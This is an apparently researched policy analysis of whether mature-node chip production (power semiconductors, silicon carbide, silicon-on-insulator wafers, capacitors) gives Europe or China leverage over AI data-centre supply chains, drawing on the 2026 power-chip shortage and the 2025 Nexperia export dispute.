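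The rule holds only for small price changes, not for a hundredfold rise. If every server needs a fixed number of the parts, their cost rises from 2 to 200 while the other costs stay at 98, making the server 2.98 times as expensive. If designers could cut their use of the parts enough to keep them at 2 per cent of the total cost, the server would cost only about 10 per cent more. Designers can do little to reduce the number of regulators on a server board, so the near-tripling is the better estimate.

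A hundredfold price increase means in practice that a part is unavailable, because hardly anyone would pay it. Akimitsu makes this point about gallium, which accounts for a negligible part of a chip's cost. When an input's cost share is close to zero, a higher price barely matters, but without the input nobody can make the product, and the damage is the value of all the unfinished products. China makes about 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium. It put exports under licence in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, and the price outside China rose sharply. Gallium is the best precedent for a cheap input being used as a serious threat, though few suppliers hold 99 per cent of any market.

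Clayton and colleagues use the same formula, as one component of a larger measure, to calculate how much the price of a country's basket of foreign goods or services rises when a dominant power withdraws its own from the basket. The full measure also accounts for how easily the country can switch to domestic suppliers, how much it spends on each sector, and how higher costs reduce profits. They apply it to American and Chinese power over other countries, with σ set at 6 for goods and non-financial services and 1.78 for financial services. At those values, withdrawing 90 per cent of a basket makes foreign goods about 1.6 times as expensive and financial services about 19 times as expensive. If the dominant power controls only 80 per cent of the financial services, they become about 8 times as expensive. Clayton and colleagues conclude that a target can gain a lot of security from a little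 diversification, and that an alternative provider with a tenth of the market is enough for a small or medium-sized economy to resist much of the pressure.

Some of the model's assumptions fit AI hardware badly. It covers the medium run, in which companies can fully rearrange their purchases, but a company with a finished board design cannot replace its voltage regulators in a week. The model also assumes the target is too small to affect world prices, but American AI companies are large enough that their own rush for substitutes could exhaust the supply. Both assumptions make the formula understate the damage in the first months. However, only the dominant power can make threats in the model, so nobody retaliates, and a middle power that relied on the formula alone would overrate its position.

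### Concentration by layer

The formula uses the share of supply that a government could withhold. Akimitsu provides the Herfindahl-Hirschman index as a rough guide to where such shares are high. Antitrust authorities use this index, which derives partly from Hirschman's 1945 book. It is the sum of the squares of each participant's market share, multiplied by 10,000. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal suppliers score 2,500. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

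| Layer | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |
| Primary gallium | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |
| Use of frontier models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 |

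The values are as of July 2026, and most rest on market figures for 2025. Akimitsu squares only the shares that a source names and leaves out the small remaining suppliers, so each index is a lower bound. The packaging figure, for example, is TSMC's 90 per cent share squared, and the remaining 10 per cent could add at most 100 points. Each number is also graded by the quality of its evidence, which ranges from official counts down to proxies, such as cloud revenue for installed computing capacity.

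Akimitsu warns that concentration is not the same as market power, since new suppliers may be able to enter easily or the buyer may be strong. Measured concentration also depends on how one defines the market. Akimitsu gives Taiwan 92 per cent of leading-edge logic production, while the European Commission gives it 77 per cent of foundry capacity.

An index of firms can also understate how concentrated a market is by country, which matters for questions about governments. The index of 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory reflects supplier shares of 57, 22 and 21 per cent. Two of the three suppliers are South Korean, so an index by country would be roughly 6,600. For frontier models, the index by developer was around 490 in 2025, but the index by home country is above 5,000 because nearly all of the developers are American or Chinese.

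The index also leaves out time and substitutes, the other half of the formula. EUV machines score 10,000, but a factory that already has its machines can keep printing chips for a while if deliveries of new ones stop. Conversely, a particular voltage regulator could come from an unconcentrated market and still have no replacement that fits the board. Akimitsu has no row for mature-node chips, so only evidence about particular parts can show whether they belong near the top or the bottom of the table.

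### The argument for mature-node leverage

The argument that mature-node factories give a region leverage over frontier AI depends on five premises, all of which must be true. Most of them spell out Dylan's conditions. The one about legal power comes from Farrell and Newman.

1. AI needs these chips. Data centres must contain mature-node parts of the kind the region makes, and must be unable to run, or at least to expand, without them. That the parts are cheap does not count against this premise.

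2. Nobody can replace the region's share in time. The relevant share is the region's share of a specific part, not of mature-node chips in general. "In time" means before the buyers' stocks run out and other factories have increased their output, or before engineers have redesigned the board around a different part.

3. The region's government can lawfully withhold the chips. It needs legal power over the factory, the company or the export, and it must be able to use that power against the chosen buyers. A company with plants in several countries might fill the order from one that lies outside the government's reach.

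4. Withholding hurts the target more than the region. The region's losses include its chipmakers' sales and the customers who leave for good, as well as any harm to its own car and machinery makers if the cut-off cannot single out AI companies. Its gains depend on the harm reaching whoever makes the decision it wants to change.

5. The region can withstand retaliation. The United States could restrict exports of accelerators, design software or access to the models themselves, and it could move the dispute into finance or defence. The region has to hold out for longer than its opponent needs to find other chips.

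## How far AI data centres depend on mature-node chips

In 2026 the builders of AI data centres ran short of power chips, the switches and regulators that turn electricity from the grid into the low-voltage current a processor uses. The shortage is the best evidence yet that frontier AI needs older factories, and it gave the companies that own them more bargaining power. Infineon, the largest European maker, had to ration supply to its customers. But Europe has leverage only if those customers also can't switch to other suppliers for long enough to matter.

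### The shortage of 2026

Many power chips are made on 8-inch (200 mm) wafers. Newer plants use 12-inch (300 mm) wafers, which have 2.25 times the area and yield more chips per pass. TSMC and Samsung both began cutting their 8-inch capacity in 2025, and TSMC plans to close some of its 8-inch plants completely by 2027. EMSNow's *Rising AI-Driven Demand for Power ICs and Capacity Cuts* reports a survey by the market research firm TrendForce, which put the fall in global 8-inch capacity at 0.3 per cent in 2025 and 2.4 per cent in 2026. With AI servers also increasing demand, TrendForce projected that 8-inch factories would run at 85 to 90 per cent of capacity in 2026, up from 75 to 80 per cent in 2025. Some foundries warned customers of price rises of 5 to 20 per cent.

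Prices later went beyond that range. By September 2026 several foundries had raised their mature-node prices by 10 to 45 per cent, according to the Chinese trade-press round-up *晶圆代工业，集体涨涨涨* (丰宁, 2026). *多家晶圆代工厂，酝酿涨价* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, says that the Taiwanese foundry UMC is running above 90 per cent of capacity and promising larger and broader price increases in 2027. Its rival Powerchip was reportedly quoting 40 per cent more. TSMC has told several chip designers that its mature-node prices will rise in January 2027, according to TechNode's *TSMC to raise mature-node foundry prices starting January 2027* (2026).

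The chipmakers passed on the cost and sometimes more. TrendForce News' *Infineon to Lift Prices Starting April 2026* (2026) reports that Infineon raised some prices on 1 April, after telling customers that rapid AI data centre construction had left it short of certain products. It raised prices again on 1 July, the date Texas Instruments had set for its own second increase of the year, according to TrendForce News' *Infineon Announces Second 2026 Price Hike Effective July 1* (2026). Futurum Group's *Infineon's €5 Billion Dresden Fab Reshapes the Global Power Semiconductor Supply Chain* says roughly 20 chipmakers, including STMicroelectronics, raised power and analogue prices by a reported 10 to 25 per cent. Prices of some high-end parts for AI servers reportedly rose by up to 85 per cent. These are market reports, and Infineon blamed energy and materials as well as demand, so scarcity explains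 only part of the rise.

Customers' behaviour is better evidence of need than the prices are. Infineon's chief executive and finance chief told investors in August that the company's AI power chips were "in allocation", meaning it was sharing out a limited supply (Hanebeck and Schneider, *Analyst Call Intro Statement*, 2026). Several large customers had signed or were negotiating contracts that reserve capacity for years ahead and include some advance payment, which companies seldom do when they have a ready alternative.

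AI also depends on mature nodes for more than power chips. TSMC wants to cut its 12-inch mature capacity too, but TrendForce's *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs* explains that the company is moving cautiously because customers for its most advanced chips also need the old lines. Those lines produce server management controllers and the photonic chips that carry data as light. AI therefore does need mature-node chips, but these factories belong to TSMC, so the dependence gives Europe no leverage in this case.

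### From the grid to the processor

Power conversion inside a rack is the end of a longer chain, and the power needs protection and monitoring throughout, as Creative Strategies' *GPU Tsunami Beneficiaries* describes. Transformers first lower the grid's alternating current from thousands of volts to hundreds, and a battery system covers interruptions. The rack's power supplies then deliver direct current at around 50 volts. Converters on each tray lower this, commonly to about 12 volts, and regulators beside the processor reduce it to the voltage the processor needs.

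The last step uses the most chips. A regulator connects its 12-volt input to the output and disconnects it hundreds of thousands of times a second, while a coil and some capacitors smooth the pulses into a steady voltage. The output voltage equals the input voltage multiplied by the fraction of time the switch is on, so producing 0.8 volts from 12 requires it to be on about 7 per cent of the time. A processor that draws 1,000 watts at 0.8 volts takes 1,250 amperes. Designers spread that current over many regulators working in parallel. If each one handles 50 amperes, one processor needs 25.

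High currents also waste power in the rack's wiring. A rack that draws 120 kilowatts needs about 2,200 amperes at 54 volts but 150 at 800 volts. The heat lost in a copper conductor rises with the square of the current, so the same copper would waste roughly 220 times less power at the higher voltage. Nvidia is therefore moving to 800-volt distribution, and TechInsights expects high-voltage direct current to appear in data centres from 2027 (*Power semiconductor for datacenter power distribution*, 2026).

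Higher voltage generally needs more wafer area, because a switch that blocks a high voltage requires a thicker layer of silicon that conducts poorly. In a simple silicon switch, the resistance of a given area rises roughly with the voltage to the power of 2.5. The current falls as the voltage goes up, however, so for the same power and the same percentage loss the designer can accept a resistance that rises with the square of the voltage. The area needed is then

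A ∝ V^2.5 / V² = V^0.5.

By this rule, moving the same power at 800 volts instead of 54 takes nearly four times as much silicon. More elaborate silicon structures need less area, as do silicon carbide and gallium nitride, which block a given voltage with a much thinner layer. Even with these, an 800-volt rack needs extra chips to bring the voltage down and protect the circuits. Total chip area also grows because the racks draw more power.

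Hanebeck and Schneider's *Analyst Call Intro Statement* (May 2026) puts the value of the power chips in an AI installation at $100 to $250 per kilowatt, with an average of about $175. At that average, a 120-kilowatt rack would contain $21,000 of power chips, slightly more than Morgan Stanley's highest estimate for a Blackwell rack. A gigawatt of such racks would need about $175 million of power chips, while the racks would cost $25 billion at $3 million each. A buyer would pay several times the normal price for the chips if the alternative were to leave the racks idle.

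### Who else makes power chips

The best general figures are for discretes and modules, which are individual power switches and packaged groups of them. Infineon's *Second Quarter FY 2026 Quarterly Update* (2026) reproduces the research firm Omdia's estimates for 2024, when the market was worth $32.8 billion.

| Company | Home | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Infineon | Germany | 17.4% |
| onsemi | United States | 8.5% |
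| STMicroelectronics | France and Italy | 6.9% |
| Mitsubishi | Japan | 4.6% |
| Fuji | Japan | 3.9% |
| Hangzhou Silan | China | 3.4% |
| BYD | China | 2.9% |
| Semikron | Germany | 2.7% |
| Vishay | United States | 2.6% |
| Toshiba | Japan | 2.6% |

The three European companies on this list together have 27 per cent. The figures include sales from factories anywhere in the world, so they overstate what Europe could hold back at its borders. Infineon, for example, makes power chips in Malaysia as well as in Germany and Austria.

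European firms do better in AI than in the general market. Investing.com's *Infineon outlines AI data centre roadmap with €8-12bn SAM target* (2025) reports that Morgan Stanley expects Infineon alone to take at least 30 to 40 per cent of spending on power chips for AI data centres. Quartr's *Infineon Technologies (IFX) Status Update summary* (2026), which covers an Infineon investor event, gives the same range and describes it as in line with the company's past share of power chips for business servers.

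Infineon's sales suggest an even higher share. Its data-centre sales were €2.2 billion in the financial year to September 2026, including €1.7 billion from AI, according to Trend's *Infineon mit Rekordquartal und optimistischem Ausblick* (2026). The €2.2 billion is about $2.5 billion, or half of the $5 billion that TechInsights forecasts for all data-centre power chips in 2026. The figures cover different months and probably different products, so half is better treated as an upper bound on Infineon's share than as an estimate.

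There is no comparable figure here for STMicroelectronics in AI power, but it is one of the suppliers Nvidia has named for its 800-volt design. TipRanks lists the others as Infineon, Rohm of Japan, and the American companies Monolithic Power Systems, Navitas and Texas Instruments. onsemi (2026), also American, has announced a larger role in Nvidia's modular server architecture. *The Server PSU and Power Systems Space* (jasonagee), a blog on the industry, also lists Renesas of Japan and Innoscience of China as suppliers of power devices and modules.

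Taiwan mostly manufactures other firms' designs. Liu and Chen, in *Cloud AI's ripple effect*, found in talking to the industry that chip designers who lose their place on TSMC's 8-inch lines can turn to Vanguard, Powerchip or Chinese foundries. South Korea's DB HiTek also gained bargaining power during the squeeze (Wang 2026, *DB HiTek gains pricing power as 8-inch supply tightens*). These foundries widen the choice of suppliers in normal times but had little spare capacity in 2026. *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (Chen 2026) describes designers who had orders but could not get the chips made.

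Competition also varies along the chain that carries power from the grid to the processor. According to Silicon Saxony (2026), a German industry association, the research firm Gartner called Infineon "the company to beat" in AI data-centre power but warned of strong competitors at the final conversion stage, beside the processor. That stage has the most voltage regulators, and an outage there would stop a server just as one at the rack's power supply would.

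### How long a replacement takes

Replacing a supplier can take from a few weeks to several years, depending on how much of the work is already done. If a server maker has approved two companies' voltage regulators for the same position on a board and loses one supplier, it can order more from the other, provided that company has stock or capacity. If it has approved only one, engineers must find a part with suitable electrical behaviour, perhaps change the board, and test the result under load. The testing is hard to skip because a regulator that responds too slowly to a sudden jump in the processor's power demand can crash the machine.

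TrendForce estimates that a new chip takes nearly a year to get from tape-out, when the designer hands the finished layout to the factory, to mass production. Moving an existing chip to a different foundry also takes time because the new factory's transistors behave a little differently, so TrendForce expects TSMC to spread its cuts in 12-inch capacity over one to three years. Building a new factory takes even longer. Infineon began building its latest Dresden plant in 2023, opened it in July 2026 and will spend part of 2027 installing equipment.

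AI hardware turns over much faster than cars or industrial machines, and each new generation of accelerator gives the buyer a chance to change suppliers of power and analogue chips. Vicor, an American power specialist, once had design wins with Nvidia, Google, AMD and Intel, but SemiAnalysis reported that Monolithic Power Systems then replaced it in Nvidia's H100, the generation before Blackwell. Futurum Group argues that power and analogue suppliers are hard to dislodge because a customer who has designed in a part may keep it for a decade, but this argument mainly concerns cars and industrial machines.

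Buyers may also find ways to use fewer separate power chips. Analog Devices, an American chipmaker, has agreed to pay $1.5 billion for Empower Semiconductor, and Futurum Group reports that Nvidia, AMD and Intel are working on voltage regulators inside the processor package. If they succeed, the most valuable part of the conversion chain could move away from Infineon and its direct competitors. A threat to cut off supplies would give these companies another reason to speed up that work.

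### What losing the European suppliers would cost

The substitution formula from the leverage discussion gives the rise in power chip prices after a cut-off, once buyers had rearranged their purchases. The table applies it to Europe's 27 per cent share of the general market, the top of Morgan Stanley's range for Infineon's share in AI, and the upper bound of one half. The last two columns give the extra cost for a rack that contains $21,000 of power chips.

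| Share lost | Price factor, easy to replace (σ = 5) | Price factor, hard to replace (σ = 1.5) | Extra cost per rack (σ = 5) | Extra cost per rack (σ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 1.08 | 1.88 | $1,700 | $18,400 |
| 40% | 1.14 | 2.78 | $2,900 | $37,300 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 4.00 | $4,000 | $63,000 |

Even the worst case adds only about 2 per cent to the cost of a $3 million rack. That is too little to change any AI company's plans, and the US government would hardly notice it.

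The first months would look different, because the formula assumes that buyers have had time to change their designs. Until then, the number of racks that can be completed matters most. Suppose European companies supply 40 per cent of AI power chips and stop, while the rest of the industry is running at 90 per cent of capacity. The other suppliers can raise their output by a ninth, from 60 to about 67 per cent of the original total. Once stocks ran out, a third of the planned racks would lack parts. This is the strongest version of the argument for European leverage, and a loss on that scale would get the US government's attention.

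However, AI uses only a small part of the world's power chips. If data centres buy $5 billion of them in 2026, replacing 40 per cent would take $2 billion of chips. The non-European companies sold about $24 billion of discretes and modules in 2024, so they would have to divert roughly a twelfth of their output from cars, appliances and industrial machines. This comparison is loose, because the years and product definitions differ, and a production line that makes switches for car motors cannot always make regulators for GPUs. But AI customers can outbid almost anyone else for these chips, which make up less than 1 per cent of their costs.

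Chipmakers were already making this kind of switch in 2026. Infineon moved front-end capacity from its weak electric-car drivetrain business to AI data centres, and TrendForce describes foundries moving lines from display drivers and image sensors to power chips. The industry also had spare capacity. James forecasts in *Chip industry update, Q2 2026*, a trade-press review, that power-chip capacity as a whole will run well below full use until 2027 or 2028. Hanebeck and Schneider expected idle capacity to cost Infineon around €650 million in the 2026 financial year, even though the company could not meet demand for its AI parts that year. The shortage was therefore more of particular parts and qualified lines than of factories, and companies can relieve that kind of shortage in months.

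A European ban on chip sales to AI companies would also free European capacity. Infineon could offer it to the car and machinery makers its rivals had just dropped to supply AI companies. After a period of requalification, the world's factories would be making much the same chips as before, but for different customers. To prevent this, European governments would have to stop their own chipmakers from selling to anyone, which would hurt European carmakers first.

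How long the disruption would last depends on server makers' stocks and approved alternatives, which they do not publish. If they had second sources for most positions, the worst might be over within a quarter. If they needed new chips for many of them, the year that TrendForce gives is a fair guess. A year's delay would matter in a field that moves as quickly as AI, but a government could impose it only once, because customers would redesign their products to avoid relying on European parts.

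### Narrower European positions

Power chips as a whole have too many suppliers to be a chokepoint, but a region may have more leverage in a specialised material or process.

Silicon carbide, which suits the high-voltage end of the power conversion chain, is one possible dependency. A TrendForce projection cited in Borecraft's *SiC And GaN Suppliers Are The Next AI Rack Bottleneck* puts silicon carbide and gallium nitride together at about 17 per cent of data-centre power systems in 2026 and more than 30 per cent by 2030. *Infineon, Locks*, a market commentary on masukngab.pages.dev, reports second-hand a Bank of America forecast that Infineon will have 37 per cent of the market for silicon carbide in data centres in 2027 and 2028, and STMicroelectronics about 15 per cent. That market barely exists yet, but if the forecast is right, two European companies will supply about half of it.

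Losing 52 per cent of supply would multiply the price by 1.2 if silicon carbide parts are easy to replace and by 4.3 if they are hard to replace. There are unusually many alternative suppliers. Wolfspeed and onsemi in the United States and Rohm in Japan all make these devices, and Germany's Bosch is converting a plant in California to make them. James describes a two-year price war in silicon carbide wafers that ended only in 2026. Rohm wrote off ¥163 billion on its silicon carbide business, and Wolfspeed went through bankruptcy, so both would gladly take Infineon's orders. Infineon is also putting its new silicon carbide capacity in Kulim, Malaysia (Evertiq, *Infineon expects more than 20% growth*, 2026), where a European export ban would have less direct force.

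Gallium nitride chips switch very quickly, which lets designers use smaller coils and capacitors in power converters. Infineon was the first to make them on 300 mm wafers and is starting production in Villach, Austria. It competes with Navitas, Texas Instruments and Innoscience, among others, and all of them need gallium, nearly all of which comes from China. A European threat to withhold these chips would therefore depend on China continuing to supply gallium.

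Optical links may give Europe more leverage. Data centres increasingly move data as light, and silicon photonics puts the light-guiding channels on a chip made with mature-node equipment. These chips usually start from a silicon-on-insulator wafer, which has a thin layer of silicon on top of a layer of glass. Light travels more slowly in silicon than in glass, which keeps it inside the silicon channel. The French company Soitec is the leading maker of these wafers. It transfers a very thin film of silicon from one wafer to another, a method that is difficult to reproduce with the uniformity that optical chips need.

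Soitec's position resembles a chokepoint more than Infineon's does, because photonic chips from factories in several countries begin with the same kind of wafer. But Soitec does not have a monopoly. It has licensed its method to Shin-Etsu of Japan, and GlobalWafers of Taiwan also makes silicon-on-insulator wafers. Soitec's leverage depends on how much photonics-grade material these two could deliver within a few months, and how long chipmakers would need to approve it. A photonics factory with several months of wafers in stock could wait out a short interruption. Most existing data-centre links use other kinds of optical chips, so a cut-off would at first affect the newest designs more than the installed ones.

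Europe is weaker in the photonic chips themselves. STMicroelectronics makes them at Crolles in France, but TSMC, GlobalFoundries in the United States and Tower in Israel make them too. An AI company that lost access to Crolles would have to redesign its chip for another factory's process, which could set it back a product generation. Few AI companies are likely to depend on a single supplier in this way.

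The cheap part that comes closest to a real chokepoint in an AI rack is the ceramic capacitor, a tiny component, not a chip, that steadies the voltage. James reports that a GB200 NVL72 contains about 440,000 of them, and that Murata of Japan and Samsung Electro-Mechanics of South Korea control an estimated 80 to 85 per cent of the supply good enough for AI. By the formula, losing 80 per cent of that supply would raise the price to 1.5 times its current level if capacitors are easy to replace and 25 times if they are hard to replace. No European power-chip maker has a share close to that.

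### What the shortage gave the chipmakers

The shortage brought Infineon higher profits and large orders. The profit margin of the division that sells most of its AI power chips rose from 20.4 per cent in the quarter ending in March 2026 to 30.8 per cent in the quarter ending in September. The company expects close to €4 billion from data centres in its 2027 financial year, about a fifth of its sales. Trend reports that data-centre orders placed or under negotiation totalled more than €10 billion by November.

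Other European firms gained less. STMicroelectronics reported strong orders and tight supply in several product lines in July, but its power and discrete division still lost $99 million in the quarter on revenue of $464 million. Liu and Chen found that most chip designers could not easily pass on higher foundry prices, and that only large international suppliers such as Infineon had strong bargaining power.

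All of this is pricing power, and the reservation contracts may even weaken political leverage. Customers who have paid in advance have a claim on Infineon's output for years, so a government that blocked deliveries would leave a German company to refund them and perhaps pay damages. It would also put at risk the fastest-growing part of the company's business, shortly after contributing about €1 billion to the Dresden factory that serves it.

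Public accounts of the shortage describe price letters, prepayments and new capacity. Neither Infineon's statements to investors nor the accounts by TrendForce and Futurum Group mention a government withholding power chips or attaching conditions to their delivery. This is weak evidence that no government tried, because private diplomacy might not appear in such documents.

National governments would have had to coordinate any European attempt. The German Marshall Fund points out that they, rather than Brussels, hold most export-control powers. Germany could restrict what Infineon ships from Dresden, but Infineon's Villach plant is in Austria, and STMicroelectronics' plants are mostly in France and Italy. If Germany acted alone, some of Infineon's AI customers could order from STMicroelectronics' plants in Crolles or Catania instead.

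## China's mature-node capacity and the Nexperia dispute

In October 2025 China used chips to apply political pressure by blocking exports from the Chinese plants of Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes some of the cheapest parts in electronics. Carmakers in Europe, Japan and North America prepared for stoppages. No European government appears to have used the 2026 shortage of power chips, which are much more complex than Nexperia's, in the same way. The Nexperia dispute is the clearest real test of three premises of the argument for mature-node leverage: that a government can lawfully withhold the chips, that doing so harms it less than its target, and that it can withstand retaliation.

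### A Dutch company with a Chinese owner

Nexperia sells diodes, transistors and simple logic chips, more than 110 billion a year according to its *Update on company developments* (2026). It makes wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, then packages and tests most of the chips at Dongguan and Wuxi in China and at sites in Malaysia and the Philippines. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics group, has owned the company since 2018.

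By two company estimates, more than half of Nexperia's output passed through one plant in Dongguan, China. S&P Global's *Dutch move on Nexperia triggers nervousness among auto suppliers and OEMs* reports Wingtech's chairman as saying that about 80 per cent of Nexperia's capacity for finished products was in mainland China in mid-2025, and that Dongguan had 70 per cent of that, or about 56 per cent of the total. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026) reports that the head of Nexperia's Chinese business put Dongguan's share at about 70 per cent of all shipments.

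The dispute began with American pressure. In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. In June 2025 American officials warned the Dutch that Nexperia might lose access to the US market if its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, stayed in post, according to court papers described in Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). Zhang was also Wingtech's controlling shareholder. On 29 September BIS issued the 50% Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries more than half owned by listed companies, including Nexperia, as S&P Global notes.

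The next day the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used since 1952. The order let him block or reverse decisions at Nexperia, but it did not transfer ownership. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) justifies the order by accusing Zhang of improperly moving assets, money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity, so that Europe might be unable to get Nexperia's products in an emergency. By that account, the minister was acting to secure supply, not to gain leverage. But Transport Topics' *Europe's Auto Industry Braces for Chip Interference Soon* reports, citing people involved in the carmakers' crisis talks, that the move followed pressure from Washington.

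On 1 October the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which hears disputes over how companies are run, acted separately at the request of members of Nexperia's board. It suspended Zhang, appointed an outside director with the deciding vote, and placed all but one of the company's shares under a trustee's management. The minister could withdraw his order at any time, but he had no power over the court's measures.

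### The block and the carmakers

China soon imposed export controls that applied only to Nexperia's Chinese sites. Nexperia had been sending wafers from Hamburg to Dongguan for cutting, packaging and testing, and could no longer bring the finished chips back. The ban affected around 80 per cent of Nexperia's end products, according to a company figure in electrive's *Automotive industry warns of production disruptions amid semiconductor crisis* (2025).

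S&P analysts estimated in a report carried by LexisNexis that a car often contains dozens to hundreds of Nexperia parts. Other companies make similar parts, but carmakers told officials that finding and approving replacements would take months. ECG's *Nexperia Crisis* (2025), a briefing from the vehicle logistics trade association, describes companies building up stocks and rationing parts between models. Nissan set aside 25 billion yen ($163 million) for supply risks, partly because of Nexperia. European Business Magazine's *Europe’s Carmakers Face ‘Devastating’ Chip Crisis as Nexperia Supply Crunch Deepens* reports that Volkswagen, BMW, Stellantis and Renault were adjusting schedules and cutting shifts at plants in Germany, France and Spain. Disruption continued after the ban ended, and in December Honda planned to halt production at plants in Japan and China.

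The European Commission puts the lost output at an estimated €5 billion, citing a European Business Magazine article written during the crisis. According to the article, unnamed "industry data" suggested the shortfall could cost over €5 billion in the last quarter of 2025. This was a forecast, and the true loss may have been smaller because exports resumed about halfway through the quarter. The Commission also cites an estimate that chip shortages cost the European car industry over €100 billion in 2021 and 2022. Even a fraction of €5 billion would be a large loss from a ban on such cheap parts.

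### Why packaging carried the pressure

China's power came from controlling the last stage of production. The Hamburg plant could still make wafers, and the Dutch minister could veto decisions at headquarters, but the Dutch order had no force over Chinese customs, so it failed to keep finished chips flowing out of Dongguan. Beijing had jurisdiction over the Dongguan plant and a legal instrument that could single out one company, the two things that Farrell and Newman say a state needs before it can use a hub. China's Nexperia ban therefore easily meets the premise about lawful power.

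Europe could also withhold the wafers that Dongguan needed to package chips, and deliveries from Europe did stop, though the two sides disagree about why. Nexperia (2026) accuses its Chinese units of refusing to buy wafers on normal commercial terms and of not paying other parts of the group, while the head of the Chinese business told Yicai Global that it could not obtain wafers from the overseas factories. Whoever was responsible, the stoppage was the closest the dispute came to testing whether a European mature-node factory could be used to apply pressure.

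The Chinese units did not return to headquarters' control. They began looking for other wafers in the last quarter of 2025 and brought in a 12-inch process from Chinese manufacturers at the end of the first quarter of 2026. By July and August they had reached risk production, the early runs a factory makes before a process is fully proven. Their manager expected all three main product lines to have an entirely Chinese supply chain by the end of the year. If that is accurate, replacing the European wafers would take about a year, whereas customers of the packaged chips were in difficulty within weeks.

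The two cut-offs differed partly in timing. A ban on finished chips affects a car factory as soon as its stocks and its suppliers' stocks run out. A ban on wafers affects the packaging plant first, and the plant's customers only after the plant has used up its remaining wafers. A region that makes wafers but sends them abroad for packaging is therefore exposed to a ban that acts faster than the one it can impose.

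### Who gave way

President Trump met Xi Jinping in late October 2025. Under the deal that followed, China agreed to let trade resume from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year. Shipments restarted in early November. On 19 November, Karremans suspended the Dutch order, seven weeks after issuing it, and described China's steps as a show of goodwill. The court's measures remained in force, so Wingtech did not regain full control. Dow Jones first implied that it had, then corrected the story (see the note to Calatayud and Kirby (2025), *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner*).

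| Who | What it could withhold | What it wanted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | American technology and customers | A new chief executive | The Dutch court suspended Zhang, and Washington later suspended its own rule |
| China | Packaged chips from Dongguan | An end to the Dutch order and the court's measures | The minister suspended the order, and the court's measures stayed |
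| Nexperia's headquarters | Wafers from Hamburg and Manchester | Control of the Chinese plants | The Chinese plants found other wafers |

China came out ahead in the autumn of 2025. It gave up a weeks-old ban on exporting Nexperia chips, and the US and Dutch governments dropped measures it objected to. But it is hard to say how much the ban contributed. Beijing had also tightened exports of rare earths and battery materials that October, so Trump had other reasons to want a truce. The Dutch concession is better evidence, since the Netherlands was in dispute with China over Nexperia alone. Even so, China had eased the ban before the Dutch minister suspended his government's measure, so the suspension looks like the Dutch half of an exchange. The Netherlands would hardly have offered it without the threat of a new ban.

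China did not get everything it wanted. Its government and Wingtech went on to demand that the court ruling be reversed (Saha, 2025, *Wingtech demands reinstated control of Nexperia*). The Dutch government maintained that the proceedings had to remain free of political interference. Threats against a minister can only affect decisions that the minister has the power to make, so judicial independence gave the Netherlands some protection that it had not needed to plan.

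The premise about costs is harder to judge. A few weeks without exports from one company hardly hurt the Chinese economy, while production at some of Europe's largest employers was at risk. China had less to lose, both in euros and as a share of its economy. But shares in Wingtech, Nexperia's Chinese owner, lost more than 70 per cent of their value in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026), though the ban is only one of several possible causes. Nexperia's headquarters has been adding packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and with outside manufacturers, so a second ban at Dongguan would stop fewer chips. Hirschman's point that dependence prompts efforts to escape it applied to both halves of the company.

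China could also withstand retaliation better than the Netherlands. It had a large domestic market for the chips made in Dongguan and could restrict other exports if the dispute spread. China's export ban largely hurt carmakers in the Netherlands' neighbours, and the EU was soon mediating between The Hague and Beijing. This suggests that a small country's ability to hold out depends on its allies' willingness to bear the damage as well as its own.

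### The split in 2026

On 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation into Nexperia's management and kept its October measures in place. Just Auto's *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe* lists the court's concerns, including the company's careless handling of a conflict of interest, a change of strategy without internal consultation as sanctions approached, and broken agreements with the economics ministry. The court also found that the split between Nexperia's Chinese operations and the rest of the company had severely disrupted production.

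Both sides then sued. Wingtech is claiming 8 billion yuan in a Chinese court, which at its request froze Nexperia's shareholdings in five Chinese subsidiaries, worth about 2.14 billion yuan (€274 million), according to Evertiq's *Chinese court freezes Nexperia assets worth €270 million* (2026). Nexperia (2026) replied that the freeze did not affect its operations. In November Nexperia claimed $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang and the Chinese units, and won an injunction protecting its intellectual property in the EU, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

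On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia and to withdraw two of its claims in China, with fines of up to €300 million in total. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court-appointed officials are looking for investors who might take a majority or minority stake. Wingtech says the officials proposed leaving it with the Chinese companies while outsiders took control of the rest. The officials deny that they are now trying to do this. Wingtech will appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

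American export rules can influence who runs the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia even while one of them, the Affiliates Rule, is suspended. BIS has extended that suspension to 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). Nexperia officials nonetheless argue that returning control to Wingtech would endanger the company because of export controls in several major countries.

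### No sign of damage to AI suppliers

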